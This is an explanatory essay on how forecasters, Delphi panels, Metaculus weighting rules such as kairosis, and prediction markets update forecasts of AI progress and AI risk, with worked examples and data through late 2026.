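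The tournament's questions resolved within months, and forecasters could see their scores and rankings throughout a season, so those who updated badly could find out and improve. People who forecast human-level AI or human extinction get no such feedback, so they may keep updating badly for decades.

The pace of news also differs. All the expected movement in a forecast on an 81-day question happens within those 81 days, whereas a typical month justifies only a tiny revision to a forecast about 2050. If people's answers vary randomly by a few points, that variation could easily be larger than the effect of a month's news.

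Some AI measures instead move rarely but by large amounts. The METR measure of task length roughly doubled with a single result in May 2026. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, which release a few very informative results. An excellent forecaster of an AI measure like this might leave her forecast unchanged for four months and then revise it by 30 points, which would put her in the worst group in the table above.

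They doubt that gradual events explain their results, because the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and the pattern also held on questions where the status quo changed. That makes the findings more credible for sudden political events. It is weaker evidence about AI, where one model release can affect dozens of questions at once and a forecaster who misses it will be wrong on all of them.

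People who updated often were also no more accurate in their first forecasts. Later corrections can make up for a poor first forecast on a question that resolves in three months, but the first forecast matters much more on a question about extinction, where little decisive evidence may arrive before the outcome. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel compared the same people's answers nine months apart, which is closer to the extinction case than anything in the tournament.

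### When people see the group's earlier answers

If forecasters each have different information, showing them one another's answers should help. A Delphi survey asks an anonymous panel the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the organiser shows everyone a summary of the group's answers, often the median, and sometimes people's reasons.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes ten experiments at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Fourteen groups of students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions of the kind answered in an almanac. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's answer more accurate and face-to-face discussion made it less accurate.

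The answers in a Delphi usually converge, but this is poor evidence that they have become more accurate. If the earlier group of five, who answered 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%, all moved halfway to the median just to fit in, their new answers would be 12.5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 55%. The gap between the highest and lowest would halve, so the group would look much more certain, even though the median would still be 20% and the forecasters would have learned only what the others think.

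Convergence improves the forecast if the least informed people change their answers the most. Suppose the person at 90% has good evidence and doesn't change their answer, while the two people with the lowest forecasts realise they were guessing and move up to 20%. The mean rises from 33% to 38%, but the median stays at 20%, so an organiser who reported only the median would miss the improvement.

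In Dalkey's results, how much people changed their answers depended on how far they were from the group median, as we would expect if they were conforming. It also depended on how far they were from the true answer, which they hadn't seen, so knowledge must have played some part too. It is doubtful that this carries over to AI forecasts, because some of the students probably half remembered the right answers, which forecasters can't do for events in 2040.

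Dalkey also found that the wider the spread of first-round answers, the larger the group's average error, which makes the first-round spread a useful warning. The spread is less informative after people have seen the group's answers, because they may have moved closer together for social reasons. Organisers should therefore publish the first-round spread as well as the final one.

Later research suggests that a panel can make more revisions without making better ones. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), people made forecasts, saw other people's opinions and could then revise. Group size had a U-shaped effect on how likely people were to change their forecasts, but no effect on how much the changes improved them.

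In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that some pressure towards consensus remains even when panellists are anonymous. For example, a panellist who expresses great confidence may seem to have high status, whether or not she knows more. However, Rowe and Wright (1999) argue that laboratory studies may underestimate what a well-run Delphi can do, and they call for more research on how people change their judgements between rounds.

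### Should people see their own old answer?

These experiments don't test whether hiding a person's previous answer would prevent anchoring, though it seems like an obvious remedy. Dalkey compared anonymous feedback with discussion, and Bolger and colleagues varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of seeing one's own previous answer.

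The best forecasters in Atanasov and colleagues' study made small changes because they had good reason to trust their earlier answers. An earlier answer can reflect hours of work, and a forecaster who can't see it may replace a careful 12% with a hurried 20%.

Hiding old answers also adds noise. Suppose a person who can't see her last forecast gives answers that vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The expected squared difference between two such answers is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. The earlier example assumed that real news adds 0.002 a month, so most of her apparent revision after one month would be noise. For the average of 50 people whose noise is independent, the 0.005 falls to 0.0001. Hiding old answers would therefore do little harm to the group average but make individual revisions very hard to interpret.

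An organiser could ask forecasters for a fresh answer first, then show them their old one and let them choose a final number. If fresh answers average 35%, old answers average 20% and final answers average 24%, people have moved most of the way back to their old answers. Once the questions resolve, the organiser can score the fresh and final answers to see whether moving back made the forecasts more or less accurate. Short-term AI questions, such as what benchmark scores will be at the end of the year, could give a first result within months.

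## How do forecasting tournaments keep a group forecast current?

A tournament question can stay open for years after most forecasters have stopped thinking about it. The volunteers in Atanasov and colleagues' study made only about two different forecasts per question. Many of the forecasts on an open question therefore predate the latest news, and the organisers have to decide how much weight to give the older ones.

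### Four ways to treat old forecasts

Suppose five people forecast 10% before an important piece of news, and five others forecast 40% after it. With equal weights, the mean is 25%, which none of them forecast.

Exponential decay multiplies a forecast's weight by the same factor for each unit of age. If the weight halves every month and the first five forecasts are two months older than the rest, each old one counts a quarter as much as a new one:

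(5 × 0.25 × 10% + 5 × 40%) / (5 × 0.25 + 5) = 34%.

A blunter rule keeps the newest 20% of forecasts and drops the rest. Here that leaves two forecasts and a mean of 40%.

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. It publishes the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Suppose five people forecast 10%, and then five new people forecast 40%. The new forecasts hold 75% of the weight, so the median is 40%. If the new people arrived one at a time, the third would move the median from 10% to 40%, whereas an ordinary median would need six of them. Real crowds give more varied answers, so their median moves in smaller steps.

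As a rule of thumb, on a Metaculus question with N forecasters, about √N people have to answer or update before the group forecast changes substantially. That is 10 people on a question with 100 forecasters, and about 44 on a question with 1,900. Metaculus weights forecasts by their order, not their dates, so the last few answers still get the most weight on a question that has had no new forecasts for two years.

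### Why dropping old forecasts can hurt

An old forecast lacks the latest news, but it still helps to cancel out other people's individual mistakes. Suppose each person misses the figure that the evidence justified at the time by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On a typical Metaculus question the forecasts have a spread of about 18 points, according to *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025). Let b be the number of points by which the news should have moved everyone, and w the weight of an old forecast relative to a new one. With five of each, the expected squared error of the mean is

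(w/(1 + w))² × b² + (20²/5) × (1 + w²)/(1 + w)².

The first term is the harm from out-of-date forecasts and the second is the harm from individual mistakes. The table gives the total, in squared percentage points, for a large and a small piece of news:

| Rule | News worth 30 points | News worth 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, equal weights | 265 | 49 |
| Old forecasts at quarter weight | 90 | 56 |
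| Five new forecasts only | 80 | 80 |
| Newest two only | 200 | 200 |

After big news, the old forecasts should count for almost nothing (the best w is 0.08). After small news, they should count for more than two thirds as much as the new ones. Keeping only two forecasts works poorly in both cases, because two people's mistakes don't cancel out well.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, examine this balance between recent forecasts and a large enough crowd. They use data from a geopolitical tournament, with questions lasting weeks or months, and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which looks up to several years ahead. They start from the premise that forecasts should become more accurate as the event approaches. Their suggested remedies include giving older forecasts exponentially less weight and keeping only the newest 20%.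 Keeping 20% is much safer on a question with many forecasts, where it may leave nearly 200, than on one with ten, where it leaves two.

Another option is to model the gaps between people's updates. Hassoun and colleagues point to a 2014 model by Ville Satopää and others that handles rarely updated forecasts, which standard time-series methods can't. In models of this kind, the group's belief is a hidden quantity that drifts over time, and each forecast is a noisy measurement of it on one date. With the 20-point noise above and the earlier drift of 0.002 a month, a forecast that is *a* months old has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.002*a*. This error doubles after 20 months, so a forecast that old should count half as much as a single fresh one. In a large group, old forecasts should lose weight sooner, because they all predate the same news and averaging can't remove an error they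 share.

### How kairosis finds the last change of opinion

The best weight for an old forecast depends on how much opinion has changed since it was made, which a fixed rate of decay doesn't account for. Kairosis estimates this change from the forecasts and weights each one by the probability that it came after the group's last real change of opinion.

The calculation starts with a prior, a probability for each possible change point before anyone looks at the forecasts' values. Hassoun and colleagues put all R forecasts in order of time and assume a probability p of 1/10 that opinion changes between one forecast and the next. The prior probability that the last change came at forecast r is then

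p(1 − p)^(R − r),

because there has to be a change at r and none in the R − r steps after it. Recent change points therefore start out more likely than distant ones.

The next step is to see how well each possible change point fits the data. Hassoun and colleagues divide the range from 0% to 100% into five equal bins and count how many forecasts fall in each bin, before and after the point. If N forecasts came after it, with n1 to n5 of them in the five bins, the likelihood of the later group is

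4! × n1! × n2! × n3! × n4! × n5! / (N + 4)!

Five forecasts in one bin give 1/126, and five forecasts in five different bins give 1/15,120, so agreement within the group makes the change point 120 times as likely. The earlier group has a similar formula that penalises scatter less, since old forecasts may come from several periods with different opinions. A change point fits well when the forecasts on each side agree, even if the two sides differ.

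The posterior probability of each change point is the prior multiplied by the two likelihoods, scaled so that the posteriors add up to 1. A forecast's weight is the running total of these probabilities at the time it was made. In an example with three possible change points, Hassoun and colleagues get posteriors of 0.5%, 95.9% and 3.7%. Forecasts made between the first and second points therefore get a weight of 0.005, those between the second and third about 0.96, and those after the third 1.

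With the same settings, the probability of a change between the fifth and sixth of our ten forecasts is about 61%. The old forecasts have an average weight of 0.07 and the new ones 0.94, so the weighted mean is about 38%.

Hassoun and colleagues also illustrate the method with a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. Forecasts shifted upwards in early August, around the time his campaign handed documents to a Senate committee investigating Russian interference. By 10 October, forecasts made since the shift had weights of at least 0.8, while earlier ones had weights below 0.25.

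The bins are too wide for some of the forecasts that matter most in AI governance. If a group's estimate of extinction risk rises from 1% to 15%, every forecast stays in the lowest bin and kairosis misses the change. To detect it, an organiser would need narrower bins near zero. For questions that ask for a number or a date, Hassoun and colleagues already set the bins according to the spread of existing forecasts, and the same approach might work for small probabilities.

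### The test on 650 Metaculus questions

Hassoun and colleagues tested kairosis on 650 yes-or-no questions, which were open for an average of 145 days and drew an average of 893 forecasts. They scored each rule at an early, a middle and a late date. These are the average Brier scores:

| Weights | Median of forecasts | Mean of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |
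| Newest 20% only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |

The kairosis median reduced the plain median's error by an average of 6%, a small improvement but more than six times its standard error. Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts made almost no difference, so having fewer forecasts seems to have offset the benefit of using newer ones.

Exponential decay scored worst because it reduced the weight of older forecasts very quickly. Hassoun and colleagues matched it to the kairosis prior, so a forecast lost half its weight after about seven newer ones. On a question with 893 forecasts, the newest 22 held 90% of the weight. A much slower decay would score close to the plain median's 0.143, so the result counts against only this rate of decay.

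The test doesn't include the rule that Metaculus uses. The data didn't link forecasts to people, so Hassoun and colleagues couldn't keep only each person's latest forecast. Their plain median counts all ten forecasts from someone who revised nine times, including the nine she abandoned. Kairosis would probably gain less on a platform that had already removed replaced forecasts.

They also tried kairosis on more than 200 questions that asked for a number or a date, as questions about the arrival of general AI do. The median improved by about 4%, which could be due to chance. On some of the yes-or-no questions, the crowd's forecasts moved the wrong way and the kairosis forecast moved with them, which no method of weighting by date can prevent.

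Weighting people by their past accuracy has improved Metaculus's group forecast only slightly. The site used to publish a second forecast that was weighted by each person's record. For questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary group forecast (lower is better). Metaculus retired the weighted forecast in November 2024.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that the group forecast is less accurate on questions where it has moved more, with a correlation of 0.26 between movement and the Brier score. Hard questions would produce this correlation even if everyone updated perfectly, because a forecast that starts near 50% has both the most expected movement and the highest expected Brier score. The correlation is therefore not evidence that updating does harm.

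### Getting people to come back

Platforms can only weight forecasts that people have made, so they also try to bring forecasters back. One way is to average each person's score over the time a question is open, as Metaculus does in its *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*. Someone who updates a week after the news loses a week of better scores.

Metaculus also has a button for reaffirming an old forecast, which then counts as new. *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* suggests sorting questions by the age of one's last forecast to find those that need attention.

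Forecasts can also expire. By default, Metaculus emails forecasters a reminder, then withdraws their forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless they update or reaffirm it. After a withdrawal, they earn no score until they forecast again. Metaculus announced changes to this feature in June 2025.

When old forecasts expire, the group forecast can move even though nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%. A reader who saw only the graph might look for news that day to explain the drop.

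A limit of 10% of a question's lifetime works well for short questions. On a question open for a year, forecasts expire after about five weeks. But the Metaculus question on general AI opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199, so the default limit there is almost 18 years. Scores also give forecasters little incentive to update when a question may take a decade or more to resolve.

### The forecast for general AI, 2020 to 2026

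That question asks when somebody will publicly announce a single AI system that can pass four tests. One test is a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to tell the system from a human. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria.

The series below combines dated copies of Metaculus pages with figures that others quoted at the time. The values for January 2022 and June 2025 come from *Futures with Digital Minds*, and the value for January 2025 comes from Sandkühler and colleagues.

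| When | Median date for general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 |
| January 2022 | 2055 | 33 |
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | 35 |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | 10 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | October 2031 | 8 |
| January 2025 | 2031 | 6 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| June 2025 | 2033 | 8 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | 8 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
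| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

The 25-year rise between 2020 and 2022 has no obvious cause. GPT-3 was new when the question opened, and some forecasters may have lost confidence when no successor appeared, but that is a guess.

The fall that followed is easier to explain. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a drop of about 25 years within a single year and gave progress in language models as the probable reason. PaLM, a large language model from Google, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could chat and play video games, appeared in the spring of 2022. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 in March 2023. Ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported that general AI was now about ten years away. The AI Impacts survey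 recorded a 13-year shift only in October 2023, so anyone watching Metaculus saw expectations change about seven months earlier.

In the first half of 2025, the crowd's median date moved about three years later, reaching 2033 by June. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives the same year for July, so the launch of GPT-5 in August can't have caused the shift. Meanwhile, Todd finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The crowd may have moved in the wrong direction, but nobody can score its forecast until the question resolves.

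By late 2026 the forecast date had moved earlier. Two copies of the page saved by Longterm Wiki show it moving seven months closer in under three weeks, between late February and mid-March. It then moved much further, to April 2030, by November, a period that included GPT-6 Astra and near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* also links to a 10 November post whose authors had moved their own forecast for explosive AI-driven progress back to 2027.

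Someone who checked the question only in February 2025 and November 2026 would have seen medians of 4 April 2030 and 15 April 2030. They could easily have concluded that opinion had hardly changed in 21 months, and would have missed that the median had moved three years in one direction and then back.

### Did each move predict the next one?

Long runs of moves in one direction would suggest that the crowd was slow to take in the news. Three of the entries above are too rounded to rank against their neighbours. Without them, the forecast moves nine times and changes direction three times out of a possible eight. If a fair coin decided the direction of each move, there would be three or fewer changes about 36% of the time, so these dates show no clear sign of predictable drift. A complete daily series would allow a much stronger test.

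People who tried to extrapolate the trend did badly. In the discussion under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter fitted a line to the forecasts since the start of 2022. The line showed the predicted date moving 16 years closer per year, which implied that AGI (artificial general intelligence) would arrive at Halloween 2023. Others replied that this result depended largely on the choice of line, and that a single steep update in early 2022 fit the data just as well. The general AI question was still open three years after that date.

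A median date is also a poor subject for this test, because it should move later when time passes and nothing happens. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), as it stood in February 2025, the crowd put 25% of its probability before October 2026, 50% before April 2030 and 75% before April 2038. If we spread each quarter evenly, about 10% fell in the eight months to the end of October 2025. A forecaster who learned only that no such system had appeared would remove that 10% and rescale the rest. Her new median would be the date at which the old curve reached

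0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 55%,

which is late 2031, about 19 months later than before. The actual median moved by 38 months, so the calendar could account for up to half of the change. It probably accounts for less, since few people can have thought general AI as likely in 2025 as in 2026, and most of the move had happened by June. A cleaner test would follow the probability of general AI by one fixed date, such as the end of 2030, because that probability should have no expected drift at all.

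### How many people are behind the number

The general AI question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025, about 1,800 by the end of October 2025 and about 1,900 in November 2026. These totals don't show how many people had answered recently, but the weighting rule suggests that few forecasters determine the median. Of 1,900 forecasts, the newest 59 hold half the weight and the newest 190 hold nine tenths.

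This keeps the forecast responsive, but it also lets a small group move it. If 60 people submit forecasts on the same day after a dramatic headline, their forecasts carry about half the weight until others respond, even if most of the 60 overreact.

It also makes changes in the median hard to interpret. About 100 people joined between October 2025 and November 2026. If nobody else had updated their forecast, those newcomers would have held about 70% of the weight and could have moved the median date by years. Some earlier forecasters surely did update, but readers can't tell from the published median how much of the change came from those updates and how much from newcomers.

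### Two questions with similar names

Metaculus has a second, easier question about AI, which is often confused with its question on general AI. Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, seven months before the other. At the end of October 2025, its median forecast was October 2027, almost six years earlier than the median for general AI. The Decoder's headline about "human-like AI by 2026" referred to the weak version, and the same article gave a forecast of 2031 for the stronger one.

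The title of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* seems to have changed. Its web address still contains the words "artificial general intelligence" and refers to the system being "publicly known of", not "publicly announced". A leak could satisfy the first phrase but not the second. The available medians are too far apart in time to show whether the new wording moved the forecast. Metaculus says it prefers to clarify questions early, before many people have forecast, because changing their meaning later can unfairly damage forecasters' scores.

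Mixing up the two questions causes a more obvious error. In December 2024, the weak question's median on Metaculus was December 2026. Someone who quoted that date as the AGI forecast, then checked the general AI question in October 2025, would have thought the forecast had slipped by six and a half years, when the weak question's median had moved by only ten months.

Weakly general AI was forecast to be a little over two years away in March 2023, two years away in December 2024 and still two years away in October 2025. Between the last two forecasts, the predicted date moved ten months later, almost exactly the time that had passed. A forecaster who believes the chance is the same every month, and sees nothing happen, would produce this pattern, but so would one who enters "two years" at every visit without reconsidering the question.

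## Do prediction markets react faster, and can they price AI risk?

Metaculus's group forecast still contains last year's forecasts, so Metaculus has to decide how much weight to give them. A market doesn't have to do this, because its forecast is the current price. Anyone who hears news early can also make money by trading before others do.

### How a trade moves a price

The Good Judgment Project ran play-money markets alongside its forecasting tournament. Each contract paid $100 if an event happened and nothing if it didn't, and each trader started with $10,000. In some of these markets, people traded with a program that always quoted a price and raised it as they bought. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give its pricing rule:

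price of "yes" = $100 × e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that people have bought, and b controls how much each purchase moves the price. The project set b at 250. When Y and N are equal, the price is $50. Buying 100 "yes" contracts then raises the price to $59.87 and costs about $55 per contract on average.

Suppose the price is $50 when news comes out that makes the event 80% likely. Three traders read the news one after another. Each keeps buying until the price reaches $80 or their $10,000 runs out:

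| Trader | Spends | Price before | Price after | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $50.00 | $66.50 | $3,700 |
| Second | $10,000 | $66.50 | $77.50 | $1,100 |
| Third | $2,900 | $77.50 | $80.00 | $45 |

The first two traders have the same opinion and spend the same amount, but the first expects to earn more than three times as much because she traded earlier. The example also shows how a price can lag behind the news. One trader can't afford to move it all the way, so it stays too low until others notice the news.

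In a prediction market, nobody has to discard old answers. Someone who bought contracts at $30 last month still owns them, but her old opinion doesn't keep the price from rising. If she disagrees with the new price, she has to trade again to influence it.

Other markets have no such program, and traders post offers to one another. Old offers can stay open after news arrives, but forgetting them is expensive. If a trader has left an offer to sell at $50 and the event becomes 80% likely, somebody will quickly accept it, and she will lose $30 on average.

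### Markets against polls

A prediction poll is a forecasting tournament of the kind described earlier. Pavel Atanasov and others compared polls with markets in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market, where they traded with one another, or to a poll, where they worked alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

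Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' lead was largest early in long-running questions. This is discouraging for markets on AI risk, where a question may stay in its early stage for decades.

The type of market explains part of that result. In the 2024 paper, Atanasov and colleagues report an experiment that randomly assigned people to trade either with one another or with the automatic program. Over 147 questions, the average Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, was 0.245 when people traded with one another and 0.211 when they traded with the program. The difference was greatest early in a question and tended to be larger when few people traded.

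They then compared markets that used the program with team polls on 136 questions. The 2017 comparison had excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, but this one included them:

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

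Polls scored 0.015 better than markets on average, which could easily be chance. The plausible range is from a 0.035 advantage for polls to a 0.005 advantage for markets. Skill mattered more than format, with superforecasters scoring 0.045 better than ordinary forecasters even though their groups were less than a third of the size. Even two teams of superforecasters, 24 to 28 people in all, beat the full poll of ordinary forecasters. The comparison between formats is weaker for superforecasters because the researchers assigned only the ordinary forecasters at random. Most superforecasters chose a format or stayed with the one they knew.

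These scores do penalise slow reactions. As in their study of updating habits, Atanasov and colleagues scored forecasts daily, here using the market's price at midnight. Suppose news should raise a forecast from 30% to 80%, and the event then happens. On a typical 82-day question, reacting a week late adds

7/82 × 2 × (0.7² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.077

to the average score, more than the whole advantage of using superforecasters. Few questions have news that large, and neither paper measured reaction times directly. But if markets often took in big news a week before polls did, a tie would be surprising.

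Markets may also combine forecasts better than simple averaging does. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, find that averaging helps almost entirely by cancelling out random errors, while markets also reduce bias and make better use of information spread across many people. Markets still miss some of that information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining prices with traders' stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone. An organiser already running a market could collect those probabilities with little extra effort.

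### How prices moved after the Riemann proof

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified the proof (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

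Real-money traders soon changed their forecast for another famous problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with a quickly checkable answer can also be solved quickly. The price of a contract on its resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). These two prices don't show whether the rise took an hour or several days. An annual survey could have left the old forecast in use for months.

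Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% had been too low. The 5% is more worrying, because it was the price about ten weeks after an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Like P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Traders may have had good reasons to think P versus NP was much harder, but the Riemann proof quickly changed their minds.

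The Metaculus crowd was also behind. In July 2026 it forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement its forecast was still around 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters hadn't updated their answers, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. This isn't a clean comparison of the two methods, because only one of the questions was about the problem that had just been solved.

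Markets can react more easily when the news nearly settles the question. For example, Manifold's market on Olympiad gold reached 93% on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Working out what a result means for a different question takes more judgement, as the P versus NP price shows.

Traders can also react quickly to false news. Over a Labor Day weekend, false rumours spread that President Trump was seriously ill or dead. On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, the chance of Vice President Vance taking office by the end of the year rose to 15%, according to Fortune.

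A market can in principle react before any public news. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, a week before it announced its own Navier–Stokes result. Anyone who believed the rumours could have bought contracts, and outsiders would have seen the price rise. But such a market pays people for trading on secrets, perhaps their employer's.

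### What traders and experts expected a year earlier

For the Navier–Stokes result, we can compare a market with a panel from the year before. In July 2025, traders on the Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* gave a 31% chance. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a similar question in its second round. Its median expert gave 20% by 2030, according to Aigazine, and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025).

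The panel's question, as worded in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, also counted AI that would "substantially assist" in a solution, so it should have produced the higher number. The traders were therefore closer to what happened, but one event can't show that markets are generally better.

Another pair of Manifold markets shows how much the price can depend on who happens to trade. On the same day, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025–2029, while the almost identically titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31%. Nobody had closed this gap, although a trader could have bought "yes" at 31 in the second market and "no" at 45 in the first. That pair costs 76 in play money and pays 100 whatever happens,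 as long as both markets resolve the same way.

A forecasting site can have the same problem when few people take part. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had 18 forecasters and a median date of August 2035. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, it had 17 forecasters and a median of December 2035.

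### How much money is behind the prices

Few people trade contracts on distant AI achievements. Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* gives the trading volume of a contract on Polymarket, another real-money exchange, and Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* provides a comparison with a question about an AI company:

| Contract | Platform | Volume | Traders |
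|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | Manifold | 66,000 in play money | 173 |
| Year AI solves one (the 55% market) | Manifold | 2,400 in play money | 46 |
| Year AI solves one (the 31% market) | Manifold | 10,000 in play money | 53 |
| Anyone solves one by the end of 2025 | Polymarket | $50,000 | 228 |
| Anthropic's value when it goes public | Polymarket | $319,365 | not given |

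By comparison, Gouker (2026) reports in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* that Kalshi handled about $142 billion of trades in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $50,000 changes hands about every three seconds. Volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it, so the amount at stake in these small markets is lower than the volume shown in the table.

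Even the Anthropic market, the busiest dollar market in the table, gives only a rough forecast. It displayed an 18% chance of a value between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion. But a "yes" cost 21 cents and a "no" cost 85 cents, so nobody was offering to pay more than 15 cents for a "yes". If news raised the true chance from 18% to 20%, no one could profit by trading on it, and the displayed forecast could stay the same.

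### Money tied up for years

A contract that pays in 2035 also has to compete with a savings account. If the chance of an event is p, the interest rate is r and the contract pays $1 in T years, a "yes" is worth

p / (1 + r)^T.

If traders think an event has a 50% chance of happening, a contract that pays $1 in nine years is worth 0.50/1.42, or about 35 cents, at 4% interest. A reader who takes the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that traders think the chance is 35%.

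The "no" contract is also worth about 35 cents to someone who believes the probability is 50%. A "yes" and a "no" together pay exactly $1, so their prices normally add up to about $1. She will therefore buy "yes" only below 35 cents, and "no" only when "yes" is above 65 cents. Between those prices she keeps her money in the bank, so news could move her belief from 50% to 60% without leading to a trade.

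The effect is even larger for small probabilities. Someone who believes the chance is 5% won't buy "yes" above 3.5 cents, and won't bet against the event until "yes" costs more than 33 cents. So a long-dated contract on an unlikely disaster could stay far too expensive for years, because a sensible trader would have no reason to correct it.

These gaps disappear if the exchange pays the same 4% on money held in contracts. A trader can also avoid the wait by selling early. If she buys at 40 cents and others push the price to 50 cents a month later, she makes 25%, and the lost interest hardly matters. This works only if other people soon agree with her and want to trade.

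### Pushing the price on purpose

Somebody who wants AI to look more dangerous, or less, can try to buy the forecast they prefer. With the Good Judgment Project's pricing rule, b at 250 and contracts that pay $1, raising a price from 5% to 15% costs only

250 × ln(0.95/0.85) ≈ $28.

The usual reply is that manipulation gives other traders a chance to profit. A trader who still believes the probability is 5% can buy "no" at 85 cents and expect to get 95 cents back on average. If the contract ends in three months, the expected return is almost 12%, and somebody will probably make the trade. If it ends in nine years, the expected return is only about 1.2% a year. A savings account at 4% is better, so the false price may last.

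A sponsor can make manipulation more expensive by raising b. With b at 25,000, the same push costs about $2,800. But someone with real news would also need a hundred times as much money to move the price, and the sponsor's largest possible loss on a market that opens at 50% rises from about $170 to $17,000.

### Betting on extinction

A "yes" contract on human extinction is worthless to its owner, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. Its price should be close to zero whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 50%, and paying traders interest doesn't change that.

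A loan can get around part of this. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried person $100 today, and the worried person agrees to pay back $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. At 4% interest, $200 in ten years is worth about $135 now. The worried person gains if

(1 − q) × $135 < $100,

where q is the chance of extinction within the ten years. This requires q to be above 26%, so accepting the loan says something about what the borrower believes. However, the sceptic has to trust the borrower to repay, and someone who badly needs $100 might accept it without worrying about extinction at all. An exchange would normally avoid that risk by holding both people's money until the end, which would leave the borrower with nothing to spend beforehand.

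Contracts on smaller disasters can pay the winners, but they may become illegal. *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* (Gouker, 2026) reports that the US Senate passed a bill in November 2026 to ban bets on death, assassination and war. If the bill becomes law, it could rule out contracts on AI accidents that kill people.

### When the contract measures something else

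A contract needs exact rules, which can make its price a forecast of something other than the risk. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows a contract that pays only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which funds the prizes, officially awards one. Traders gave this a 3% chance of happening before 2027 and 38% before 2030.

The Riemann proof shows how large the difference can be. Computers had checked every step, but the institute withheld its $1 million, saying that mathematicians must also understand the proof and that the proof must gain broad acceptance, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Someone using the contract to track AI's mathematical ability could see a low price after AI had already solved the problem.

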